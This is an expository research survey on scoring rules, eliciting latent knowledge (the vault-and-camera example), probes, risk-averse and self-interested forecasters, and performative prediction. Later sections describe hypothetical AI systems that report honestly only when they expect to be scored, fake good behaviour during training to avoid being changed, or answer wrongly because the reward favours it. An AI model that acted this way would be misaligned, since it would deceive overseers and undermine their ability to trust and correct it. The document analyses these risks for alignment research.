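Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows only the base rate, and they count silence as reporting the base rate. Under one of their rules, which is V-shaped, a report affects the score only through whether it is above, below or equal to the base rate. Suppose 20% of submissions contain a certain mistake. Such a rule could give a score of 0.5 for silence, 1 for correctly pointing out the mistake and 0.375 for wrongly claiming it. A student who knows only the base rate then expects 0.5 whether they claim the mistake or stay silent, while one who has found the mistake scores higher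 by mentioning it.

Without this assumption, the rule rewards exaggeration. A student who thinks there is a 25% chance of the mistake expects a score of 0.53 if she states flatly that it is there, which is more than she would get by saying nothing. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it cannot reward her for writing "possibly".

The text scores ranked the students' reviews much as the instructor did, and more closely than scores computed from the students' numerical ratings. They also matched the students' overall course grades better than the instructor's own scores of the reviews did. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores could help train language models, but they did not try it. Such a training reward would still depend on a fallible judge, because the proper rule scores only the entries that the language model extracts. If the model interprets a cautious remark as a firm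 claim, the student receives the score for the firm claim.

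## Why scoring observable predictions does not elicit latent knowledge

Developers can correct for a fallible judge if someone can find the right answers to a sample of the questions. Sometimes nobody can, even though a model may have computed the answers while predicting something else. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about facts that its training signal does not check directly. A proper score on the model's predictions does not reward the model for revealing this knowledge, and training it to answer questions may not elicit it either.

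### The vault and its camera

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would like best.

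Suppose the system is choosing between two plans. Under the first, the diamond stays in place with probability 0.95, and the camera shows whatever is there. Under the second, the machinery swaps the diamond for a glass copy, and the camera shows what looks like a diamond with probability 0.999. The predictor maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.95 and 0.999 as the probabilities that the camera will show what looks like a diamond, but anyone who picks the plan with the higher number loses the diamond.

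In this example, the y in S(q, y) records whether a diamond appears on camera. The predictor is not lying, because nobody has asked it about the diamond itself.

The predictor may still represent the swap internally. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly predict the footage after such a complicated plan without working out what the plan does. The argument is weaker for a predictor that has only learned that this camera nearly always shows a diamond.

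More cameras would give the developer more outcomes to score, and a theft hidden from one camera might show up on another. But the system would then favour plans that look good on every camera. Christiano and colleagues accept that extra sensors may work in practice, but they object to relying on them because the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

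### Two reporters with the same score

The developer could instead train the AI to answer questions about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People label only cases they can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The reporter gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the developer scores it against the person's label with a proper scoring rule.

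This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that conclusion.

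| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A robber takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber leaves a perfect copy | Still there | Gone | Still there |

If the training set contains only cases like the top two, the reporters agree with each other on every case. S(q, y) depends only on the report q and the label y, so they also receive the same scores. Replacing the Brier score with the log score, or giving some questions more weight, cannot separate them. In statistical terms, the data do not identify which reporter the training has produced.

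The two reporters give different answers only when a person would be wrong, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the system chose between plans using the simulator's answers, it would again favour a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing copy.

### Predictable label errors favour the simulator

People will probably mislabel some of the training cases, so the simulator will score better than the translator instead of tying with it. Suppose the video misleads people in 1% of cases, equally often when the diamond is there and when it is gone. Suppose the simulator can predict every label, including the wrong ones, while the translator's reports depend only on where the diamond really is.

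The simulator can then report each label with certainty, for a log loss of 0. The translator cannot tell which 1% of the labels are wrong, so it does best to put a probability of 0.99 on the label that matches the truth. Its expected log loss is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056.

The exact figure depends on which cases people mislabel. If robbers steal the diamond in 10% of cases, and people miss one theft in ten but make no other mistakes, 1% of all labels are still wrong. But the translator can now predict the label with certainty whenever the diamond is there, and its best average loss is about 0.033.

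The simulator's advantage also depends on the errors being predictable. If people mislabel 1% of cases by pressing the wrong button at random, the simulator cannot predict them from the video, and both reporters have an expected loss of 0.056. Correcting the score for a known error rate of 1% would not remove the simulator's advantage when errors are predictable, because the correction assumes random errors.

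Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the same distinction between random errors and learnable ones. They study models that assert a single answer rather than a probability, and they call an answer honest if the model considers it the most likely one. They prove that, under some technical conditions, if a grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest expected reward in all circumstances simulates the grader.

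Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside. They expect developers could find ways to make errors rare enough that a training set contains none, and they consider the tie between the two reporters hard enough to break without such errors.

### Why more data and better calibration don't help

In the vault example, no recorded outcome shows whether the diamond is there in the cases that matter most, so the developer has no correct y to use in the score. A separate problem is that, in the cases where people do know the answer, more than one way of answering is consistent with all the labels.

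A better instrument can supply the missing outcome. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. From then on, astronomers could check predictions of Neptune's position directly. Similarly, the vault's owner could send in an inspector with a test for real diamonds, and the result would supply the missing y for the cases she inspects. The test would not show how the reporter answers in cases that no inspector can judge.

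More labels of the same kind do not help the translator outscore the simulator. If the two reporters agree on every easy case, another million easy cases add the same amount to both scores. A statistician who thought the translator twice as likely as the simulator before seeing these cases should still think so afterwards. If the new cases contain label errors that the simulator can predict, the simulator's total advantage grows.

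Recalibration cannot recover the missing information either. If the simulator reports 0.999 whenever the video looks normal, replacing 0.999 with another probability still gives safe and robbed vaults the same number. The developer also would not know which number to choose, because nobody has counted the undetected thefts.

Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training does not guarantee honesty. Their example is a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels a set of simple programs correctly, but would miss subtle faults in programs written to deceive. A model that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say both get a perfect training score. If the training method selects models only by score, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each result is, and it doesn't cover methods that favour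 one kind of model for reasons other than its score.

Friedl and colleagues also point out that scoring rules ordinarily encourage honesty in forecasts that will be scored, whereas a deployed model usually receives no reward for its answers. Its answers depend on how it was trained, so developers need honesty to carry over to questions that nobody will score.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

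The score alone does not separate the two reporters, so a developer could add a penalty on complexity to do so. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, whereas a translator only needs to find a few human concepts in the predictor's representation. If the translator is simpler, even a small penalty would favour it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator may not be simpler. The simulator's complexity depends on people and stays the same as predictors improve, while the translator has to work with whatever representation the predictor uses. To report how many people are in a room, for example, it might have to identify atoms from fields, then molecules from atoms, then bodies from molecules. If the predictor is unfamiliar enough, simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

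Label errors make this penalty less reliable. The following calculation, which is not in their report, uses a standard measure that adds the length of a model's description to its total log loss, both in bits. In the earlier example with 1% of labels wrong, the translator's loss of 0.056 nats per question is about 808 bits over 10,000 questions. The penalty favours the translator only if its description is more than 808 bits shorter than the simulator's. With a million questions, it has to be about 80,800 bits shorter. The developer can increase the weight on simplicity, but too much weight would also favour reporters that ignore useful details.

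A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, and the translator can reuse that result, while the simulator has to run the human model separately. Christiano and colleagues doubt only that the training questions would be hard enough for this to matter, since simulating a person takes little computation if that person can reach the answer by easy steps. They leave open whether a well-chosen set of questions could make translation reliably faster.

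*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. A simulator seems to need the predicted video, which comes at the very end, whereas a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, the simulator can answer, because viewers will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber does next. The translator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether he steals it.

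### Checking answers against each other

A developer might detect a simulator from answers that look reasonable individually but odd together. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but only one leaves a visible scratch on the lens. If the reporter describes tampering only in that case, it may be reporting what viewers can see. The developer could penalise such patterns during training.

Ordinary probability checks would not catch the simulator, because its probabilities for "still there" and "gone" can add up to 1 in every case, as a sensible person's do. A check that could catch it has to compare answers across situations, and someone has to decide which situations should have similar answers.

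A reporter could also learn to pass the checks by constructing a false story that stays consistent across all the videos people might compare, instead of simulating a person who watches one video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since people often have to choose between several consistent explanations by simplicity. They are less sure that a reporter could find the story with little computation. If keeping the false story consistent takes more computation than translating, consistency checks combined with a penalty on computation could favour the translator.

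### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also look for the information inside the model instead of relying on its answers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors on 12 datasets, but only when the prompt contained the word "Bob". They applied linear probes, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of the model's activations. These probes usually recovered the right answer regardless of what the model wrote, especially when they used activations from the middle layers.

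The result is direct evidence that a model can represent the right answer while writing a wrong one. But the vault is a harder case. Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a probe had found them. Their models also had to give right answers whenever "Bob" was absent, so representing the truth was clearly useful for the task.

A probe trained on people's labels has the same problem as the reporter. The vault's predictor may represent both where the diamond is and what viewers will think, and these agree in every correctly labelled case. A probe can therefore fit correct labels perfectly using either representation. If the labels contain predictable errors, the probe fits them better using the representation of what viewers will think.

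Probes trained without labels at least avoid copying errors in the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 work in which Burns and colleagues found patterns related to truth in a model's activations without using labels. It also cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right. These findings suggest that a model often has relevant knowledge before its answers reliably express it. They don't show whether a given pattern tracks the truth or an opinion most people share, because the two coincide on most questions researchers can check.

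### Predictors built to model hidden causes

Another approach changes what the predictor learns to predict. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design meant to estimate how likely statements about the world are, given a fixed body of evidence.

The design first rewrites most of its training documents as statements that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as observed facts. A guard's note that the diamond is safe becomes "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe", which is true even if the diamond is gone.

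The model then has to explain these records. For each claim someone makes, the design requires "the claim is true" to be one of the possible hidden causes, alongside any others the model proposes. During training, the model learns to assign probabilities to these causes that help predict the records. A user can then ask for the probability that the diamond is in the vault, rather than the probability that the guard would say it is.

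Hidden causes can be easier to infer from several kinds of evidence together. Suppose the camera shows a diamond, a scale under the pedestal records a small change in weight, and a dealer later offers a matching stone for sale. A thief swapping the diamond for a glass copy would explain all three. A model that only predicted what the guard would write could miss this explanation.

But the evidence can support a hidden cause only if that cause changes the probability of some record. If a theft would leave exactly the same records as no theft, those records cannot change the probability of a theft. A predictor that started with a 1% probability of theft should still report 1% after reading them. That report is honest because it reflects what the evidence supports, but the owner still cannot tell from it whether the diamond is there.

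The wording of a hidden statement does not determine its meaning either. Suppose every source on some subject repeats the same mistake. The model could treat "the claim is true" as if it meant "people generally accept the claim" and still predict the documents well. Bengio and colleagues say that the whole pattern of evidence has to determine the meaning. They expect the model to favor factual explanations because one fact can account for many different records, but they describe this as an assumption that needs testing. They also specify what the rewriting of sources must achieve, but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

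The design therefore addresses part of the problem by giving the model an explicit way to represent facts that nobody observed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because a model might hold information that it cannot express in the statements it uses. They argue that their safety case doesn't require a full solution, because a model would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause the kinds of serious harm they consider. They expect that training will rarely produce such a model.

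### From easy cases to hard ones

The remaining approach is to train on easy cases and test whether truthful answers carry over to harder ones. This test requires someone who knows the answers to questions that the usual labellers would get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits weakness 9, but the viewers check only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that all is well. A reporter that simulates these viewers gets the answer wrong, while a translator gets it right.

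This rules out a simulator of the ordinary viewer, but a better-informed simulator could pass by checking all 100 weaknesses and reporting what a very thorough person would conclude. That simulator would still fail if an AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person understands.

People with AI assistants can label a wider range of questions. A reporter might then simulate a person with the best available assistance and fail only on questions beyond that person's understanding. Christiano and colleagues worry that teaching people everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

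*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes another approach to the same gap by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and asking at deployment for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Suppose the evaluators in training catch 60%, 70% and 80% of thefts. When asked for the ideal level, the model might report every theft it represents, or only those that the best evaluator in training would have caught. Both answers fit all the training labels, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates.

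Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they can describe one situation where it fails. A rejection is therefore little evidence of how often a method would fail in practice. Some people they describe as optimistic about AI safety expect training on easy questions to be enough even for very capable systems.

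The impossibility theorem is compatible with this view, because real training methods tend to produce some models rather than others even when their scores are equal. Developers can test which models a method tends to produce by planting faults. For example, a tester could insert subtle bugs into 200 working programs and confirm that reviewers miss them all. A model that simulates the reviewers would call every program correct. If a model trained only on easy programs identifies 190 of the 200 as faulty, it is evidently not simulating those reviewers.

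Such a result would be good evidence that truthful answers can extend beyond what the labellers could judge. But the tester understands every planted bug, so a model that simulates someone with the tester's knowledge would do equally well. Repeating the test with testers who have greater expertise could show how far the truthful answers extend, but only up to the hardest bugs a person can plant and verify.

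## Forecasters with goals beyond the score

A proper score makes the honest report best for a forecaster that cares only about maximising its expected score. Even when the outcome is recorded and the grader is reliable, a forecaster may have reason to misreport if it dislikes risk, benefits from stating a high probability, or owns something whose value depends on the event.

### When the score is money

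Suppose a forecaster receives $100 × (1 − Brier loss) and thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If she reports 0.7, she gets $91 if the claim is true and $51 if it is false. If she reports 0.64, she gets about $87 if it is true and $59 if it is false. Her expected payment falls only from $79.00 to $78.64, while the gap between the two payments shrinks from $40 to $28. Someone who dislikes risk may well prefer the second report.

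Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give a formula for how far she should go. Let u(x) be the value she puts on receiving x dollars, and u′(x) the value of one more dollar at that point. If her report pays T when the claim is true and F when it is false, the best report satisfies

q = p u′(T) / (p u′(T) + (1 − p) u′(F)).

If an extra dollar is worth the same to the forecaster however much she has, u′ cancels and her report q equals her believed probability p. If she is risk-averse, an extra dollar is worth more to her when the payment is low, so the formula gives more weight to the outcome she considers less likely, and her report moves towards one half.

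The table uses u(x) = −exp(−x/100), a standard form under which her dislike of a gamble does not depend on her wealth. A person with this u would accept $38 for certain instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing.

| Highest possible payment | Best report at a credence of 0.7 | Best report at a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| $100 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| $1,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

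Carvalho quotes Savage as accepting the assumption that money has linear value "if only moderate sums of money are involved". Chambers, Healy and Lambert prove a formal version of this in *Dual Scoring*. If the designer of the payments knows an upper limit on this kind of risk aversion, they can make the payments small enough to keep every report within any chosen distance of the forecaster's credence, whatever that credence is. In the example, a top payment of $10 keeps the distortion below one percentage point at every credence. But such small payments give her little reason to research the question.

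Smaller payments do not make every risk-averse forecaster's reports more truthful. Suppose a forecaster values each payment at its square root and considers it separately from her other money. If her credence is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, whether the top payment is $10 or $1,000.

With more than two outcomes, risk aversion can even reverse a decision based on the forecaster's reports. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that these reports can make better prospects look worse. In one case under the log score, their formula has a risk-averse forecaster report probabilities proportional to the square roots of her credences. Suppose a project will earn nothing, $10 million or $100 million, and her credences are 50%, 0% and 50%. She reports exactly these, so the project looks worth $50 million on average. Then good news moves ten percentage points of her credence from "nothing" to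 "$10 million". The true average rises to $51 million, but her reports become 38%, 19% and 43%, which imply an average of about $45 million.

### Correcting for attitudes to risk

If the designer knows a forecaster's utility function u, he can choose payments whose utility to her equals a proper score. In Carvalho's example, a forecaster with logarithmic utility for money is paid the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, so her utility is the log score. The same payment, called the linear score, leads a risk-neutral forecaster to claim certainty.

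Carvalho's main result is that this still fails if people also distort probabilities when they choose between gambles, as many experiments suggest they do. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under a widely used formula for this bias, with its one parameter set to 0.6, someone with a credence of 0.9 does best to report about 0.70, even though the payments fit her u perfectly.

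*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) corrects the report instead of the payment. The experimenters first ask each person about events with known probabilities, to learn how that person distorts her reports. If she reports 0.64 for an event with a known probability of 0.7, they correct a later report of 0.64 to 0.7. This needs no theory of why she distorts her reports, but it takes many extra questions for each person. It also fails where different credences lead to the same report. The 93 participants reported exactly one half about 15% of the time, although it was the right answer only 5% of the time. No correction can separate the reports that stood for 0.45 from those that stood for 0.6.

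Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, attribute reports of one half to loss aversion. Under a Brier score shifted so that a report of one half pays zero, any other report risks a loss, and people who feel losses more strongly than gains avoid that risk. They correct for this by shrinking the negative payments by a fixed factor. A single factor for everyone worked about as well as one fitted to each person.

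Another approach pays in lottery tickets. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no fixed schedule of money payments can elicit probabilities from people whose risk attitudes are unknown. They then describe a way round this:

1. Compute a proper score for the report, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
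2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Pay a fixed prize if the score is at least as high as the number drawn, and nothing otherwise.

When the score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, only two payments are possible, so her expected utility rises linearly with that chance, however much she dislikes risk. She therefore does best by maximising her expected score. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) shows that a version of this method can also work for some people who do not maximise expected utility. In the paper's experiments, the method brought reports closer to the true probabilities.

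In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) obtained less encouraging results. They told participants the probability that a red urn had been chosen, asked them to report it, and offered an $8 prize under this method. At a probability of 0.8, the honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 0.7 gives 91% if it is red and 51% if it is blue. This lowers the overall chance only from 84% to 83%, which costs eight cents on average, and a participant may notice the 15-point gain for a blue urn more than the five-point loss for a red one.

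Participants who saw these chances often gave false reports, mostly too close to one half. Participants who knew nothing about the numerical incentives gave far fewer false reports, and these showed no systematic bias. A third group learned about the incentives gradually, from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose to match that of the fully informed group. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards one half, but false reports remained common. A payment rule that is proper in theory can therefore make people's reports worse when they see how it works.

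### A stake in the report

A forecaster may also benefit from the number itself. Suppose an adviser gains bq from reporting q, because clients pay more for confident advice, and also receives k times the Brier score. With credence p, his expected reward is

bq − k(q − p)² − kp(1 − p).

If he raises q slightly, he gains at the rate b and loses at the rate 2k(q − p). The two balance at

q = p + b/(2k),

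or at 1 if this is higher. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a credence of 0.7 leads to a report of 0.75. With k = 10, it leads to 0.705.

No finite k removes the distortion. An exaggeration of size e gains the adviser b·e and lowers its expected reward from the score by k·e², so a small enough exaggeration always leaves it better off. The same is true of any smooth proper score. For small stakes, the distortion is about b/(k w(p)), where w(p) is the score's weight on bets near p. The log score has much more weight near certainty than the Brier score, so it reduces exaggeration more there. With b = 0.1, k = 1 and a credence of 0.99, the adviser reports 1 under the Brier score but only about 0.991 under the log score.

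Raising k also conflicts with the remedy for risk aversion, which was to make payments small, so a client who pays a risk-averse adviser in money has to trade one distortion against the other. If the client knows b, a better solution is to deduct bq from the payment, which cancels the stake.

Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies such deductions for experts who care about the decision that follows their forecast. Suppose a company asks a division head how likely demand for a new product is to be high, and develops the product if he reports at least 0.5. Demand becomes known either way, and development is worth 0.05 Brier points to him. If his credence is 0.4, reporting 0.5 worsens his expected score by 0.01 but gains him the 0.05 from development. He benefits from misreporting at any credence between about 0.28 and 0.5. Making the score a hundred times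 larger narrows this range only tenfold, to between about 0.48 and 0.5, because he gets the full benefit as soon as his report reaches the threshold.

The company can remove the expert's incentive to misreport by deducting 0.05 from his score whenever it develops the product. It doesn't have to announce its threshold beforehand, as long as he can later verify its decision. If its estimate of his benefit is wrong by up to 0.01, he gains from a false report only when his credence is within 0.1 of the threshold. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and notes that mistakes near a threshold do limited harm, because the company is almost indifferent between the two decisions. The company can also choose a score with more weight near the threshold, where a false report could change its decision. But a deduction may leave the expert worse off than if he had declined to forecast, so the company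 may have to pay him more to take part.

### A stake in the event

An expert may also have a stake in the event, gaining or losing money from it whatever he reports. Kadane and Winkler (1988) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that if he values money linearly, the stake doesn't change his best report, because it adds the same amount to his expected payoff for every report. If he is risk-averse, he can use the forecast as insurance by overstating the probability of the outcome that would hurt him.

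Suppose the earlier forecaster, with a top payment of $100, now has a credence of 0.7 that a merger will go through. Without a stake, her best report is 0.64. If she owns shares that will gain $100 from the merger, her best report falls to 0.47, because a lower report pays more if the merger fails and her shares gain nothing. If she would lose $100 from the merger, it rises to 0.78. A client who sees 0.47 would conclude that she thinks the merger will probably fail.

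Neither small payments nor lottery tickets solve this problem. As the payments shrink towards zero, the shareholder's best report approaches 0.46. Under a lottery, her best report is 0.46 whatever the size of the prize, because winning is worth more to her when the merger has failed. Kadane and Winkler call the missing requirement the "no-stakes condition", and find that all three procedures they studied can fail when an expert has both a stake and nonlinear utility. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, use theory and experiments to study larger payments, stakes and opportunities to hedge, and report complex distortions. An expert with a stake may also try to change the outcome, which would violate a different condition.

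### Competing rewards in training

A training program that maximises average reward is risk-neutral, so a developer doesn't need lottery tickets. Something like risk aversion appears only if the developer transforms the reward nonlinearly. Suppose s is one minus the Brier loss, and she uses −exp(−s) as the reward to dampen high values. The model then faces the same choice as the risk-averse forecaster with a top payment of $100, and training favours a report of 0.64 when the probability is 0.7.

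A second reward is a more likely problem. Developers often train models on ratings from people, or from another model that predicts those ratings. If raters prefer confident answers, b is the slope of their ratings against stated confidence. Suppose the Brier score has a weight of k = 1, and ratings rise steadily by 0.1 as confidence goes from 0 to 1. Training then favours reports that are five percentage points too high. Every answer with a probability above 0.95 gets a report of 1, so users can't tell a 4% chance of error from a 0.1% chance. To keep the distortion below one percentage point, the developer would need k to be more than 50 times b.

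She can estimate b by showing raters the same answers with different stated confidences. But b may vary between questions. Raters may punish false confidence when they can check an answer and reward it when they can't, so b could be largest on the questions where users most need a warning. Subtracting one average value would then leave some reports too high and make others too low.

Existing measurements give only indirect evidence about b in real training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models tend to be less well calibrated after instruction tuning. A preference for confident answers among raters would help explain this, but instruction tuning changes many things at once, and their comparison does not isolate the effect of ratings.

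Overconfidence can also arise without raters. Damani and colleagues rewarded one model only for right answers, and it was badly overconfident because k was zero, so nothing in its reward penalized overconfidence. Adding the Brier score corrected most of the overconfidence on familiar questions, but their experiment included no opposing reward for sounding sure.

The penalty for moving away from a reference model also competes with the score, because it pulls reports towards the reference model's, whether or not those are accurate. Training can therefore lead a model to give inaccurate reports even if it has no goals of its own.

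### What training rewards and what a system pursues

So far, b has stood for a reward that the developer's program applies. A different problem arises if the trained system itself has goals. Training on a proper score makes accurate reports more common on the scored questions, but several kinds of system would produce such reports. One states its credence whenever someone asks. Another represents the score and chooses reports to raise it. A third has some other goal and reports accurately during training because training would change it if it scored poorly.

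If all three systems have the same credences and report them on every training question, they receive the same scores. They could behave differently when nobody is scoring them. The first would still report its credence, the second would have no reason to prefer one report to another, and the third would report whatever served its goal.

The formula for an outside stake shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a system gains bq by its own lights from a report of q, and expects to receive k times the Brier score with probability s. Its best report is

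q = p + b/(2sk),

up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.02 and k = 1, it exaggerates by 0.01 if it is sure of being scored and by 0.10 if it expects a score one time in ten. If it expects a score one time in a hundred, it claims certainty whatever its credence. A developer who tests it only where it expects a score would see an error of one percentage point.

A proper score may not guarantee honesty, because the theorem compares only the rewards for different reports on a question that will be scored. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a deployed model usually receives no score for its answers. A false report in deployment might bring it something that outweighs any score it could earn. This argument applies to systems that have goals beyond the current answer, can tell when a score is likely, and see something to gain from a false report. Training on a proper score does not by itself produce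 any of these properties, but it doesn't rule them out.

One reply is that honest reporting may become a habit. A system that first checks whether a question will be scored does more work than one that always states its credence, and this work does not improve its score during training, when every question is scored. If training favours simpler ways of producing the same reports, it should favour the habit. This is a claim about generalisation, so it needs evidence from questions outside the training set.

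Damani and colleagues found that the better calibration of their Brier-trained model carried over in part to unfamiliar kinds of question. The remaining error doesn't look strategic. The model often gave conflicting answers confidences that added up to more than 1, which has no obvious benefit for any goal. But these were ordinary test questions, with nothing to suggest that a false report would be useful.

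Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the word "Bob". Their result shows that a model can give right answers in one context and false ones in another, but not how often this would happen without deliberate training.

By contrast, the models in Tan and colleagues' experiments deliberately answered wrongly simply because the reward favoured it. Reinforcement alone explains that result, so the models need not have represented the score or wanted it.

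A more direct test would ask a model the same questions under different conditions. Some prompts would credibly indicate that the answer will be scored, others that it won't, and others that reporting a high probability will bring about something the model has favoured elsewhere. If honest reporting is a habit, the reports should stay the same. If they change with the prospect of a score or a gain, they depend on incentives in a way that ordinary calibration tests would miss. Unchanged reports are weaker evidence, because a model that recognises every prompt as part of a test would also have reason to report honestly each time.

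## Predictions that influence their own outcomes

A forecaster whose only goal is its score can still have a reason to misreport if its forecast changes the event. McCarthy's assumption that nobody can influence the event is more plausible for rain than for human behavior. Customers who read that their bank is likely to fail may withdraw their money, and drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another route.

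Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to "performative utterance", from the philosophy of language, and credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the concept for predictive models. A widely read AI forecaster would often influence the outcomes it predicts, but a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad in claiming that performative prediction occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

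### When the accurate report scores worst

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and publication makes the probability of a run

p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A report of 0 leaves a 20% chance of a run, and a report of 1 raises the chance to 80%. The only accurate report is 0.5, because only then does the probability after publication equal the published number. Such a report is a fixed point. The expected Brier loss is

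p(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − p(q))q² = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q².

| Report | Probability after publication | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Misreporting, (q − p)² | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The accurate report has the worst expected score because the forecaster's report now affects how uncertain the outcome is. Reporting 1 adds an expected penalty of 0.04 for misreporting but reduces the penalty from uncertainty by 0.09. A forecaster that cares only about its score will therefore misstate the probability and make the outcome more predictable, with no preference between causing a run and preventing one.

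The log score reduces the problem but does not remove it. The best reports under the log score are about 0.165 and 0.835, and after a report of 0.835 the probability of a run is about 0.70.

### How far the best report is from the truth

Let a be the amount by which the probability rises for each unit of increase in the report (0.6 in the example). Raising the report by a small amount e changes the expected Brier score in two ways. The ordinary effect is 2(p − q)e, as before. The increase also makes the event more likely by ae, and the forecaster scores 2q − 1 more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so this is worth a(2q − 1)e. The two effects balance at

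q − p(q) = a(q − ½).

When a report is accurate, changing it slightly has no direct effect on the expected score, but it still affects the score by changing the event's probability, unless the report is exactly one half or the forecast has no influence at that point. Suppose raising the report by 0.1 raises the true probability by only 0.02, and the accurate report is 0.7. The best report is then about 0.77, which makes the true probability about 0.71.

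*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper score always makes an accurate report the best one when reports can influence outcomes. For any such score and any fixed point that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, the paper constructs a world in which that point is the only accurate report but another report scores higher. If the relationship between reports and probabilities is chosen at random and is smooth enough, the best report is almost never a fixed point. This last result excludes reports that give some outcome zero probability.

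They also limit how inaccurate the best report can be. For a yes-or-no event, the best report lies within a/2 of the resulting probability under the Brier score and within about 0.22a under the log score, where a is now the largest influence at any report. For a = 0.6, these limits are 0.30 and 0.13. If a is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report under the Brier score is at most a/(2(1 − a)) away from it. This limit is 0.125 for a = 0.2, but 0.75 for a = 0.6, which hardly restricts the report.

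To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues randomly generated 948 cases with five possible outcomes each. The report with the best expected Brier score differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Nobody knows whether real predictions influence their outcomes in similar ways.

### Scores designed for influential forecasts

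A developer can shrink the error by choosing an unusual proper score. For any smooth score built from a convex curve G, with weights w on the bets, the same calculation gives

q − p(q) = a × G′(q)/w(q).

The weight w(q) is the rate at which the slope G′(q) changes, so the error is small if the slope is always small compared with the weight. For an exponential slope, G′(q) = exp(Kq), the ratio of slope to weight is 1/K everywhere, which is small when K is large. With K = 60, the best report in the bank example is 0.525 and the resulting probability is 0.515. Oesterheld and colleagues use such scores to prove that, for yes-or-no events with a known limit on the prediction's influence, the developer can make the error as small as they like.

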